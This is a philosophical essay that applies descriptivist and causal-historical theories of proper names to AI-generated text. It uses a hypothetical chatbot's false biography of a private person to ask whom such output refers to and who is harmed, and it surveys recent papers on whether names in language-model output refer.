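# When the Output of an AI Model Is About a Real Person: Theories of Reference Applied to Generated Text and Images

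## Two theories of what makes a name about someone

Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing or person it is about. Philosophers of language have two main accounts of how a proper name comes to refer to one person. Descriptivists hold that a name refers to whoever best fits the descriptions associated with it. Causal-historical theorists hold that a name refers to the person at the start of the chain of uses that led to the present one. Both accounts predate AI models that generate text, and they sometimes differ on whom a generated sentence is about.

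Suppose a user asks a chatbot who Edith Marlowe is, meaning a dental nurse in Leeds who has never been in a newspaper. The chatbot answers with ten sentences, which say that Marlowe is a solicitor from Cardiff, that she qualified in 1998, that she took money from her clients, that she lost her licence in 2014, and so on. All ten are false of the dental nurse, and it is unclear whether they are about her. They have her name in them, and she is the person the user asked about. But nothing else in them matches her, and there may be other Edith Marlowes whom they match no worse.

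The ten sentences come from a language model, a program that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The starting text, called the prompt, contains the user's question and usually some instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. The probabilities come from training. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* explains that developers take a very large body of text (encyclopedias, articles, books, websites), called the training data, and adjust the model until it predicts tokens well from their context. Then they adjust it further, often using people's ratings of its answers, to make it more helpful and honest. The trained model consists of a great many numbers, with no separate entry for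 each Edith Marlowe.

A claim about a person can get into an answer by different routes. Sometimes the model reproduces part of its training data word for word or nearly so, which is called memorization. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which a search program fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model computes its answer from the question and the documents together. Sometimes, especially when the training data contain little or nothing about a private person, the model produces the kind of sentence that tends to appear in short biographies. A fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the model's sources is a hallucination. The ten sentences about Marlowe are hallucinations, but the name in them is not, because it came from the prompt, where the user typed it with a particular woman in mind.

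### Reference by description

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill thought that a name has no descriptive content. Dartmouth may be named for its position at the mouth of the river Dart, but if the river changed course, people could still call the town Dartmouth without contradicting themselves. This view leaves unexplained what connects a name to its bearer. In *Naming and Necessity*, the text of lectures he gave at Princeton in 1970, Saul Kripke raises the question for people like Walter Scott and Napoleon, whom no living speaker can point to. What speakers know about such a person seems to be the only thing that could connect the name to him.

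Gottlob Frege, the German logician, built that answer into the meaning of names. He held that each name has a sense, a way of picking out its bearer, which can be stated with a definite description, a phrase meant to single out one thing. "Hesperus" means the star people see in the evening and "Phosphorus" the star they see in the morning, though both are the planet Venus. The sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can therefore tell somebody something new, which would be hard to explain if each name contributed only the planet to the sentence's meaning. Frege noticed that one speaker may take "Aristotle" to stand for Plato's pupil and Alexander's teacher, and another for Alexander's teacher who came from Stagira. He thought such differences tolerable in ordinary language so long as everyone was referring to the same man.

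Bertrand Russell took ordinary names to be abbreviated descriptions, and he had an exact analysis of descriptions. Let F be the description that a speaker abbreviates with a name, and G what the speaker goes on to assert. Then "N is G" means:

∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

"The F is G" means that exactly one thing is F and that thing is G. If "Aristotle" abbreviates "the last great philosopher of antiquity", then "Aristotle was fond of dogs" means that exactly one person was the last great philosopher of antiquity and that this person was fond of dogs. If nobody is F, or several people are, the sentence is false, though Frege's followers would more often call it neither true nor false.

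A single description cannot give the meaning of a name. If "Aristotle" just meant "the teacher of Alexander", then "Aristotle taught Alexander" would be true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", but it is a historical claim that could turn out to be wrong. John Searle therefore proposed in 1958 that a name goes with a cluster of descriptions, and that its bearer need not satisfy any particular one of them. Searle required only that the bearer have at least some of the properties in the cluster, which is too weak a condition to single anyone out, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names*. P. F. Strawson suggested a stricter condition, that the name "Socrates" refers if exactly one person fits a reasonable proportion of the facts that members of a community most often mention about Socrates.

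Kripke states the theory as a weighted vote, and in that form one can write it as a formula. Let φ₁ to φₙ be the properties that a speaker believes the bearer of the name N to have, and give each a weight w of zero or more. For any person y, let φᵢ(y) be 1 if y has the property and 0 if not. Then the score of y is

S(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + … + wₙφₙ(y)

and N refers to y if y is the only person whose score is more than half of the total weight, w₁ + … + wₙ. If nobody passes that mark, or two people do, N has no referent. Strawson gave every property the same weight. Kripke finds it more natural to treat the properties like shareholders in a company, some with a great deal of stock and some with none that votes.

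In Edith Marlowe's case, the cluster could be the ten sentences in the chatbot's answer, each with a weight of 1. The dental nurse then scores 0 out of 10. If nobody scores above 5, "Edith Marlowe" in the answer is an empty name, a name without a referent, and the sentences are about no one. If a solicitor in Swansea fits six of them, they are about her, even if her name is Joan Price and neither the user nor anyone at the company has heard of her. But the cluster could just as well come from the user, who believes that Edith Marlowe is a dental nurse, lives in Leeds and has a grey dog. The nurse wins that vote easily, and the chatbot has produced ten falsehoods about her. So descriptivism can't determine who the sentences are about until someone decides whose descriptions count. The original theory used the speaker's, but it is not obvious who the speaker is here.

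### Ignorance and error

Kripke's main objection is that people often refer successfully to someone even when the descriptions they associate with the name are too vague or wrong. Someone asked who Richard Feynman was may say only "a physicist or something". That description fits Murray Gell-Mann equally well, so on the description theory the name should have no referent when that person uses it. Kripke thinks it clearly refers to Feynman. Other speakers have a description that seems unique but is circular. They may identify Einstein as the man who discovered the theory of relativity, but identify that theory only as Einstein's. A circular description can't explain how the name refers to him, and Kripke requires any theory of reference to avoid such circles.

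Error is a worse problem for the descriptivist than ignorance, because a false belief can make the theory pick out the wrong person. Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke asks his audience to imagine that a man called Schmidt did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Schmidt is then the one person who satisfies the description. According to the cluster theory, when these people say "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", they are talking about Schmidt and what they say is true. Kripke thinks they are mistaken, because they are talking about Gödel.

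The story is fiction, but Kripke gives similar real cases. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had discovered first. Peano credited Dedekind in a footnote that readers ignored. People who make this mistake are not talking about Dedekind when they say "Peano". Kripke also often heard that Einstein's great achievement was inventing the atomic bomb. People who believed this did not refer to the bomb's inventor when they said "Einstein". Perhaps no single person invented it, in which case they would be referring to nobody according to the theory.

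The closest case in the lectures to the ten false sentences is Jonah. Kripke reports that biblical scholars think there was a real prophet behind the Book of Jonah, but that almost nothing in it happened to him, neither the fish nor the journey to Nineveh. They conclude that the book is a legend about a real man, not that Jonah never existed. If that view is coherent, a text can be entirely false and still be about somebody, so the chatbot's answer could be about Edith Marlowe even though none of it fits her. The case does not show that the answer is about her, however. The legend of Jonah grew up around a name that people were already using for the prophet, and the question is whether anything similar is true of generated text.

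All of this rests on judgments about cases. Kripke expects his audience to share these judgments and offers no survey. They are persuasive to anyone who shares them, but we can find out how many people do only by asking them.

Kripke's second argument concerns what might have been. Aristotle could have died in infancy or gone into some other line of work. He would then have lacked every property in the usual cluster, but he would still have been Aristotle. When people describe such possibilities, they use the name for the same man, whatever he does in them. Kripke calls an expression that behaves this way a rigid designator. "The teacher of Alexander" is not rigid, since someone else might have taught Alexander, so the name and the description cannot mean the same thing. This counts against descriptivism as a theory of meaning. But as Kripke himself says, a description could still fix whom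 the name refers to in the first place without giving the name's meaning. The case against descriptivism as an account of whom a sentence is about therefore rests almost entirely on the examples of ignorance and error.

### A chain of uses

The alternative has two steps. First, somebody fixes the reference of the name, in what Kripke calls an initial baptism. Usually the thing being named is present, as when parents name their baby. A description can also fix the reference. The London police introduced "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed a certain series of murders, and the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet disturbing the orbits of other planets. Kripke says descriptivism is correct in these cases, but that they are rare and concern the people who introduce a name, not those who pick it up later.

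The second step is transmission. The parents talk about the baby to friends, the friends talk to others, and the name passes along a chain of communication. A speaker far down the chain refers to the person at its origin even if the speaker can't identify that person or remember who passed the name on. Michael Devitt, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), describes this as borrowing, which requires only that speakers stand in the right historical relation to their lenders, whether or not they know it.

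A name's reference passes from one speaker to another only if the receiver intends to use the name with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Kripke gives the example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark. An unbroken causal chain connects the emperor to the aardvark's owner and to everyone who hears about the aardvark from him. Yet none of them refer to the emperor when they call the aardvark "Napoleon", because the owner started a new practice of using the name. Something similar may explain why children who say "Santa Claus" do not refer to the historical saint from whom the name descends.

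On the chain picture, whom a name refers to depends on its actual history, even if the speaker is mistaken about that history. Suppose someone learned "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator, but misremembers and thinks the name came from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Kripke holds that this speaker refers to the orator. Strawson, by contrast, suggests in a footnote that a speaker's identifying description may be of the form "the man Jones calls Cicero", which here would pick out the spy.

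Kripke calls this a picture, not a theory. It takes for granted the notion of intending to keep a reference, so it does not explain reference from scratch, and he doubts that the conditions he gives are sufficient. His example is a teacher who tells a class that George Smith was the first to square the circle. The teacher has a neighbour called George Smith, but used the first name that came to mind and was not trying to tell the children anything about the neighbour. A causal chain leads back to the neighbour, but Kripke says it does not seem clear to him that the children now have a false belief about the man.

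That teacher resembles a chatbot more than anyone else in the lectures does. Like the teacher's story, many hallucinations combine an invented claim, a common name and a real bearer who had no part in the story. The Marlowe example differs in one way that seems to matter. The teacher made up the name, whereas the chatbot got it from the user, whose question already used it to refer to the nurse, by a chain that goes back through neighbours and relations to her parents. Whether a model's output can count as another link in such a chain is a separate question.

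### Madagascar and the dominant source

In 1973 the British philosopher Gareth Evans gave a counterexample to the chain picture. "Madagascar" was originally a name, in a corrupted form, for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and took it to be the name of the island off the coast. Unlike the aardvark's owner, he meant to use the name just as the people he got it from used it, so he satisfied Kripke's condition, and so did everyone who got it from him. The chain picture therefore implies that "Madagascar" still refers to part of the mainland, but it refers to the island. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) has since dated the decisive shift to the sixteenth century rather than the seventeenth. The objection holds on either date, because the name changed its referent without anyone intending it to.

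Evans argued that Kripke had put the causal link in the wrong place. He held that the link that matters is between the person and the information speakers now associate with the name, rather than between the baptism and the name's present use. Anyone who uses a name has a sort of dossier of such information, and the name refers to the dossier's dominant source, the person from whom most of the information causally derives.

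This is easy to confuse with the cluster theory, since both start from what speakers believe. Evans gave no formula, but one in the same style as before brings out the difference. Let the dossier contain items 1 to n with weights w₁ to wₙ, and let s(i) be the person from whom item i came. Then the name refers to the person x for whom

D(x) = the sum of wᵢ over all items i with s(i) = x

is clearly the largest. Nothing in this sum depends on whether the items are true of x. In the story of the stolen theorem, the belief that Gödel proved incompleteness is false of Gödel, but it got into circulation because of what Gödel did, so it counts for him and not for Schmidt. Evans thus agrees with Kripke about Gödel and gets the island right as well, since by now nearly everything that people associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island.

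Evans thought dominance depended on more than the amount of information. Information that covers a person's whole life can outweigh a mass of detail about one part of it, and the reason for someone's interest in the person also matters. Dominance can also shift gradually from one person to another. Evans imagines that you get to know a man slightly, and then his identical twin quietly takes his place. At first your dossier is still about the original man, and you mistake the twin for him. Later, neither man dominates, and you have muddled the two rather than mistaken one for the other. Eventually the twin becomes dominant, and you are wrong only about when you met him.

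Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, argues that Evans's theory goes wrong where the information has an incorrect causal source, and generated text may be full of such cases. The claim "she lost her licence in 2014" may come from the records of hundreds of solicitors, blended past recognition, in which case no one is the dominant source of the ten sentences. Or the model may have attached one real solicitor's story to Marlowe's name. If the dossier is taken from the chatbot's answer alone, Evans's theory would then make the answer about the solicitor, which the nurse's friends might find hard to accept. As with the cluster theory, much depends on whose dossier it is.

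Evans set a high standard for being able to think about a particular thing and a low one for being able to refer to it by name. Sainsbury (2025) argues that these two positions conflict and that Evans's views would need major changes to be consistent. The low standard would make it easier for a chatbot to count as referring to someone by name.

Devitt's repair stays closer to Kripke. The baptism grounds a name in its bearer, and people ground it again whenever they meet the person and use the name. In his encyclopedia article, Devitt therefore calls names multiply grounded. The early groundings of "Madagascar" were in the mainland. Later, sailors and settlers on the island repeatedly used the name for it, and the pattern of groundings shifted to the island after a period when it was divided between the two. Michaelson (2022) also defends a version of the causal theory that can accommodate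 this kind of switching, so Evans's example now gives more reason to refine the chain picture than to drop it.

For private people, the difference between Evans and Devitt could be large. If a thousand web pages copied the chatbot's story about a crooked solicitor, most of the information that strangers associate with Edith Marlowe's name would come from a source other than her. On Evans's account, the name as those strangers use it might gradually stop referring to her. On Devitt's account, it would still refer to her, because her colleagues ground it in her every working day and the web pages would not ground it in anyone. The pages would then contain false statements about Marlowe, who is a nurse.

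### What descriptivists can say in reply

Descriptivists kept defending their theory after 1970, and their best replies borrow from the rival theory. An early reply changed the description, so that perhaps "Gödel" is tied to "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof" rather than "the man who proved incompleteness". Kripke has two answers. First, most people who know about the Peano axioms may by now correctly attribute them to Dedekind, yet someone who still believes Peano discovered them refers to Peano when using his name. Second, the proposal is circular if everyone adopts it. If each of us means by "Gödel" the man to whom the rest of us attribute the proof, nobody has attributed it to anyone. Deferring to experts, whose descriptions are better than the public's, might break the circle, and it helps with Feynman and Einstein. But there are no experts on a dental nurse, only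 people who know her, and experts can be wrong too.

The more serious proposal, causal descriptivism, puts the chain itself into the description. David Lewis and Frederick Kroon developed it in the 1980s. Roughly, what a speaker associates with "Gödel" is "whoever stands at the origin of the chain of uses through which this name reached me". Gödel fits that description and Schmidt does not, whatever else the speaker believes. The proposal also gives the right answer in the case of the false memory about Cicero, because the description mentions the chain that actually led to the speaker, not the one the speaker remembers. If the causal theorists ever complete their theory, the descriptivist can turn its conditions for being the referent into a description. Robert Nozick made this point to Kripke, who accepts in a footnote that a description theory would then be trivially true, but adds that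 the description would be of a completely different sort from anything Frege, Russell, Searle or Strawson had in mind.

Critics, including Devitt, reply that the description is unnecessary, because the name refers if the chain exists, and believing that it exists adds nothing. Children use names perfectly well and have presumably never thought about chains of communication. The descriptivist can answer that children know about these chains in the way they know grammar. People who hear the story about Schmidt can immediately say whom "Gödel" refers to, so they must have some grasp of what determines the reference. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson generalize this idea. They start from what speakers would say about every way things could turn out, remove whatever could prove false, and take what remains to be the meaning of the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what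 remains might be only a general theory of reference applied to one case, and that people could have such a theory without its being part of what "Socrates" means.

One can also reply to the modal argument by making a description rigid, as in "the person who actually taught Alexander", or by reading names as descriptions that always take the widest scope in a sentence. Kripke answers the scope reply by noting that the contrast between names and descriptions appears even in a simple sentence such as "Aristotle was fond of dogs", which has no "might" or "must" for a description to take scope over. The dispute continues, but little of it bears on whom a name picks out in the actual world.

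The technical dispute rests on a disagreement about control. Bianchi (2019) thinks most descriptivists are driven by the idea that speakers must have some epistemic control over what they refer to. Kripke's picture gives up that control, and causal descriptivism tries to keep it while giving up as little else as possible. The modern forms of the two theories agree on nearly every case of people talking to each other, so one can often leave the choice between them open. They could disagree about a language model. The chain picture in its plainest form requires a history and some kind of intention to go with it, while causal descriptivism requires somebody who has the description in mind. If models have no mental states, which Koch assumes for the sake of argument, only the user or the reader can have the description in mind.

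### What words refer to and what people mean by them

Speakers refer to people, just as names do, and they can do it with the wrong words. Donnellan's *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966) distinguishes two ways of using a description. In the attributive use, the speaker makes a remark about whoever fits the description. For example, someone finds the lovable Smith brutally killed and exclaims, "Smith's murderer is insane", with no idea who did it. If Smith in fact killed himself, the speaker has not said anything about anyone. In the referential use, the speaker has a particular person in mind and uses the description only to show the audience who that is. For example, Jones is on trial for the murder and behaves oddly in the dock, and an observer says, "Smith's murderer is insane", meaning Jones. The observer can succeed in referring to Jones even if Jones is innocent. Donnellan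 adds that Jones might accuse the observer of saying false things about him, and it would be no defence that Jones did not fit the description.

Donnellan's examples seemed to threaten Russell's analysis, and Kripke answered them in his 1977 paper "Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference". The semantic referent of an expression is whatever it refers to by the conventions and history of its use. The speaker's referent, in Kripke's definition as quoted in the teaching notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, is the object that the speaker wishes to talk about on that occasion and believes to be the semantic referent. The two are normally the same, but a mistake can make them differ. Suppose two people see Smith raking leaves in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and say that Jones is hard at work. Their word "Jones" refers to Jones, but they themselves were, in a sense, referring to Smith.

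Kripke claims that this distinction explains Donnellan's cases without giving the word "the" two meanings. He imagines a community that has stipulated that descriptions work exactly as Russell said. Its members would still make mistakes about who is drinking champagne, and would still call attention to a man with water in his glass by talking about "the man with the champagne". Since the same behaviour would occur in a language where Russell is right by stipulation, it cannot show that he is wrong about English.

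Speaker's reference is hard to apply to generated text. The user who typed "Who is Edith Marlowe?" had the nurse in mind, so the question has a speaker's referent, but the answer may not, because the model may have had nobody in mind. For this reason, Koch sets speaker's reference aside and asks only what the words refer to. Readers can't do the same, since working out whom somebody means is a large part of how they understand any sentence.

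Smit's (2018) notion of public reference, from *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, suits their position better. An expression's public referent is the object that best fits all the publicly available evidence about whom the speaker means. Suppose someone talks about "the richest man in the world" when that is Carlos Slim. Everything in the conversation suggests that the speaker means Bill Gates, but the speaker privately means Warren Buffett. Slim is the semantic referent, Gates the public referent and Buffett the speaker's referent. Smit defines public reference as an assessment of what a speaker means, which seems to require a speaker, but he allows that someone who rejects speaker's reference altogether could keep public reference as a relation determined by the available cues. For the chatbot's answer, the cues include the name, the question before it, any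 town or employer in the text, and whatever the reader already knows about people called Edith Marlowe.

There are then three separate questions: whom the words refer to, whom a reader takes them to be about, and who is harmed. Descriptivism and the causal-historical theory answer the first. Neither tells us how readers will take the words, which has to be found out by experiment. Who is harmed depends more on how readers take the words than on whom the words refer to. Suppose that "Edith Marlowe" in the chatbot's answer is an empty name, so that the ten sentences are, strictly speaking, about nobody. A dental practice that is about to hire the nurse could still look her up, read those sentences, and give the job to someone else. Or suppose that the name does refer to the nurse, but the reader is a landlord in Hull with a different Edith Marlowe on the list of applicants. The landlord could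 then refuse the other Edith Marlowe a home because of sentences about the nurse.

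## Arguments over whether names in generated text refer

Both theories of names assume that somebody is using a name, and it is not obvious that a language model does that. If it does not, "Edith Marlowe" in the chatbot's answer refers to nobody, however well or badly the ten sentences fit the nurse. Philosophers and linguists have argued about this in a series of papers, most of them replies to one another. Nearly all their examples are famous names, and some of their arguments lead to different conclusions when the name belongs to a private person.

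### Ants and a logic student

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example of Hilary Putnam's. Ants crawling through the sand at a picnic happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. Luke has made a mistake about Peano, since Gödel proved incompleteness. The ants have made no mistake about anyone, because any meaning in their trail comes from the person reading it. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model that outputs this sentence is more like the ants or more like Luke.

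One reason to liken a language model to the ants is that it receives only strings of symbols, and the shape of a word does not determine what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke is hardly better off. He had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article about him, which was false, and he could not tell Peano from Gödel. He still refers to Peano because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to the man. A model's training data have the same sort of history, because people wrote those sentences about Peano, whether or not the model has access to that fact.

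Mandelkern and Linzen find it plausible that a model belongs to the relevant speech community, since chatbots use language in ordinary ways, but they do not claim to have settled the question. In a footnote they accept a reviewer's suggestion that a model may belong to many speech communities, as diverse as its training data, which could make the reference of its words highly indeterminate. They add that the same is true of people on a smaller scale. This hardly matters for "Peano", because almost everyone who writes the name means the same man. But residents of a street in Leeds and readers of an Ohio newspaper might use "Edith Marlowe" for different people. A person usually belongs to one such group and knows which one a conversation is taking place in, whereas a model may have been trained on text from all of them.

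They also leave open whether a model can meet Kripke's requirement that a speaker intend to use a name with the same reference as the person they learned it from. They reject two strong versions of this requirement. If speakers had to intend the name for whoever fits their beliefs, Luke would be talking about Gödel. If they had to think explicitly about their speech community, young children could not refer to anyone. A weaker version requires only an implicit intention to go along with other people's use, which Luke has and the ants lack. They say that finding out whether models have this intention would take a good deal of philosophy of mind.

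### Design in place of intention

Koch tries to reach the same result without first settling questions in the philosophy of mind. He reads Kripke's condition as a way to exclude people like the owner of the aardvark, who take over a name and start a new practice with it. Koch then separates learning a name from using it later. People who say "Obama" for the thousandth time form no intention about whose usage they are following, so later uses must require only that the speaker not intend to depart from that usage. A model without intentions automatically meets this requirement.

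A learner doesn't join a chain just by making the same sound as the people in it. Something must also tie the learner's future use of the name to their earlier use. In people, this is the intention to use the name for whomever the others use it for, which a learner can have without knowing who that person is. Koch's main claim is that any mechanism that secures the same continuity will do, and that training is one. Developers build models to use each word "in just the same way" as the writers of the training texts did. If the models do so, the names keep the reference they had in those texts. Koch concedes that this is a contingent fact about current models, since someone could train a system to deviate from human usage.

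None of this applies to the dental nurse, who is not in the training data. But Koch says in an aside that if a user who already knows a name types it into a chat and the chatbot repeats it, the chatbot's use could in principle inherit its reference from the user's. Koch adds in a footnote that most current models do not add users' prompts to their training data, so reference acquired this way stays within that chat. On this view, "Edith Marlowe" in the chatbot's answer refers to the nurse, and the ten sentences are falsehoods about her. If another user asks the same question about a different Edith Marlowe and gets the same ten sentences, those sentences are about the other woman.

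Koch's argument about design concerns training, so it needs a small extension to cover the chat. In most documents, a name refers to the same person throughout, and a model that continues documents well will tend to use names the same way. But suppose the training data contain another Edith Marlowe, a solicitor, and some of the ten sentences come from text about her. Then two chains lead to the name in the answer, one through the prompt and one through the training data, and Koch gives no rule for choosing between them.

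Koch's adaptation of Evans's theory makes the difficulty worse. A model has no beliefs to put in a dossier, so Koch substitutes statistical data about the words that occur around the name. The name in the output then refers to the dominant source of the information that the writers of the training texts associate with it. That gives the right result for Obama. But "Edith Marlowe" refers to the solicitor if she is the one people have written about, even when the user was asking about the nurse. Koch offers the adaptation only as a rough sketch to show that the name still refers on either theory, and it does, though it may refer to a different woman.

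### Whether grammar is enough

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects to the phrase "in just the same way". A model builds numerical representations of words from statistics, and people do not appear to learn words that way. People also do things with words that a text-only model cannot, such as looking at a beach ball and calling it red.

Green thinks there is an easier way to show that generated names refer. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as items of a certain vocabulary and grammar. A phatic act doesn't require understanding what the words mean, let alone asserting anything. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili noun followed by a verb. The words still mean that the dog barks, and he may have said something true without knowing what it was. Dust that settled into the same shape on a countertop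 would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing it. Since models are plainly sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words, including names, have their usual meaning.

But a name with many bearers has no single usual meaning. Green gives the example of a model whose training data mention both the philosopher Aristotle and Aristotle Onassis, the shipping magnate, and says that "Aristotle" in its output will be ambiguous. A reference to the four causes or to Jackie Onassis will often show which man is meant. Where nothing does, there may be no fact about which man the name refers to. He also suggests that a model's human readers can help settle what its sentences mean, as people do for one another all the time.

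In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he claimed only that developers build models to carry on the practices in their data, by whatever mechanism, not that models learn words as people do. He adds that a model's inability to see a beach ball doesn't matter, because on the causal theory speakers need not be able to recognize what they refer to. He then argues that phatic acts require intentions after all. Austin's speaker utters words *as* belonging to a language, so someone whose cough sounds exactly like "go" has not said "go", however good their English. If models have no intentions, as both men assume, they perform no phatic acts.

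Koch's other counterexample bears more directly on real people. He imagines uttering a made-up name, "Buguhajorishka", that happens to belong to a real person he doesn't know of and has no causal connection to. If grammatical competence were enough, he would have referred to that person, and he thinks it is clear that he has not. Green might reply that a random noise is not in anyone's vocabulary. That reply would not cover a chatbot that, asked for a story about a crooked solicitor, combines "Edith" and "Marlowe" though no text in its training data does. Both are ordinary English names, and the nurse in Leeds has them. Koch's account implies that the story is not about her, because no chain connects her to it. It is hard to see what would rule her out on Green's account. Koch seems right about this, and the case differs from the earlier one only in who brought up the name.

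### The bank's message to Samuel

Wheeler argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that models do not join communication chains, because training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in his philosophy books. The count depends on the books, but not on whether Kant was saying anything in them. Wheeler thinks a system built on such data treats names as descriptions, roughly as Searle wrongly thought English speakers do.

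Wheeler still thinks that ChatGPT's sentences are true or false, because its designers built it to give true answers. A thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees displays a truth, even though it has no intentions. An exact duplicate of the model that arose by accident, without designers or training on human text, would not state truths.

His evidence about how the system works includes ChatGPT's own account of itself, which he prints in an appendix. When he asked why he should trust that account, ChatGPT replied that the account reproduced published documentation and involved no introspection. If so, it adds nothing to the documentation. It also does not clearly support him, because other answers in the appendix describe the model's words as inheriting their reference from human writers, and a trace of the name's past use as serving the function of Kripke's chain, which is close to Koch's position.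 His argument therefore depends mainly on the comparison with counting.

Wheeler accepts that some computer-generated names refer. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account, to which Bank of America sends messages for "SAMUEL" about shopping for a car. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but each message is for one of them in particular, because he once filled out a form, meaning himself, and the bank's computer generated the message from that form. The bank and its customers have a standing, shared intention that these names pick out customers. Wheeler thinks that nothing similar connects a name in ChatGPT's output to a person. That may be true of names from the training data, but a name in a prompt looks much like a name on a form. The user entered it with a particular person in mind, and the system's designers meant it to answer questions about whomever the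 user asks about.

His account therefore supports two conclusions about the nurse. If the name in the answer works as a description, the sentences are about whoever fits them, perhaps nobody. If the designers' purpose determines whom the name refers to, the answer was supposed to be about the woman the user asked about, and it is false of her. Similarly, a faulty thermostat gives a wrong reading of its own room, not a correct reading of some other room. The second conclusion seems better, and it is also the one that fits the bank's messages.

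### Photocopies and invented names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that a model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press, a view they call bibliotechnism. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has what they call basic reference, which only beings with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The same word in a printed copy of the biography has derivative reference, which needs only the right causal connection to an original. If a page falls into a malfunctioning photocopier, the names on the accidental copies still refer to Shakespeare, even though no one intended to copy them.

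Models mostly produce new sentences, which are harder to explain as copying. Lederman and Mahowald approach this problem through simpler programs. One picks single words at random from its data. Each word refers, but if the program happens to output "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string as a whole is a fluke and has no meaning. Another takes a sentence and replaces the name in it with a randomly chosen one. It might output "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which they consider false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence. They argue that language models preserve something more demanding, the intelligibility of their data. A model trained on gibberish would presumably output gibberish. It doesn't matter that the underlying mechanism uses only statistics, just as it doesn't matter that a photocopier responds only to ink. This is a good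 answer to Wheeler, since a count of "and" preserves none of the books' content.

Lederman and Mahowald hold that the false claims generated by the simple name-swapping program are about the people whose names it drew. Kripke was less sure about his teacher's story of George Smith. The examples differ because many people are named George Smith, while nearly every "Barack Obama" in the data goes back to one man. A program that copied one particular "George Smith" from its data would presumably refer to whichever George Smith that text was about. But a language model's output depends on many texts, so there may be no single original from which the name inherits its referent.

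Lederman and Mahowald count the prompt, along with the training texts, as part of the data from which a model's words can derive their reference. On this view, when a user's prompt contains the name "Edith Marlowe", the chatbot's use of the name is a copy of the user's. This conclusion agrees with Koch's footnote and does not depend on how one reads Kripke's condition.

Lederman and Mahowald's own doubts about bibliotechnism come from what they call the novel reference problem. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and give true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take this to be Robespierre. The answer also mentions a famous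 pamphlet on behalf of the third estate, which sounds more like the Abbé Sieyès, but the rest fits Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", so the model had no earlier use of the name to copy.

They look for a human being whose intentions could supply the reference. They consider the people who rated the model's answers in training, but expect that models without such training could do the task well enough. They also consider the designers, but another team might have built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be strange if only one team's model produced meaningful text. The user may have intended the new name to refer to whoever fits the description, but a random process could have generated the same prompt, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre. They find the reader the most promising candidate, but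 a reader can make equally good sense of letters that the wind has blown in the sand.

A simpler explanation, they suggest, is that the model itself intends the name to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. For anyone who gives that view some credence, the Marion Starlight case is some evidence that models have intentions. If they do, they might satisfy Kripke's condition literally, which would make Koch's substitute for it unnecessary.

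The passage can be about a particular person before that happens, however. Kripke allowed that a description can fix the reference of a new name, as it did for "Jack the Ripper", and anyone who knows the period can work out who Starlight is. Readers could identify a living person in the same way. If a chatbot called the nurse "Marion Starlight" but described her street, her employer and her grey dog, the change of name would do little to conceal her identity.

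### Histories that lead to more than one person

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues that Mandelkern and Linzen's case depends on a word's history being enough to settle what it refers to, which it may not be. He points out that in Kripke's own picture, intentions hold the chain together, and he asks what happens if the intentions are removed and only the causal history is left.

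His test is that a good explanation of why one thing is so rather than another must cite a difference between them. If John has paresis and José and Maryan do not, we can explain this by saying that only John had untreated syphilis. Similarly, "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, the liquid that looks just like water in a story of Putnam's, because only H₂O figures in the history of our word. But that history does not explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since oxygen was also present wherever people used the word for H₂O. Even if ordinary speakers defer to chemists, chemists themselves use "water" for purer or less pure samples depending on the experiment, and it is hard to say which of those uses people defer to without bringing back the mental states that the argument was meant to do without.

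The parallel seems harmless for a name like "Peano". The name's history leads back to Peano's mother as well as to him, but nobody worries that it might refer to her, because his family had settled that it meant the baby long before anyone trained a model. The objection is more serious when one answer has two Edith Marlowes in its history, the nurse through the prompt and the solicitor through the training data. The name traces back to both women, so its history cannot explain why the answer is about one and not the other. Ostertag grants that generated names could in principle refer if models can have referential intentions, or if reference does not require deference to other speakers' usage.

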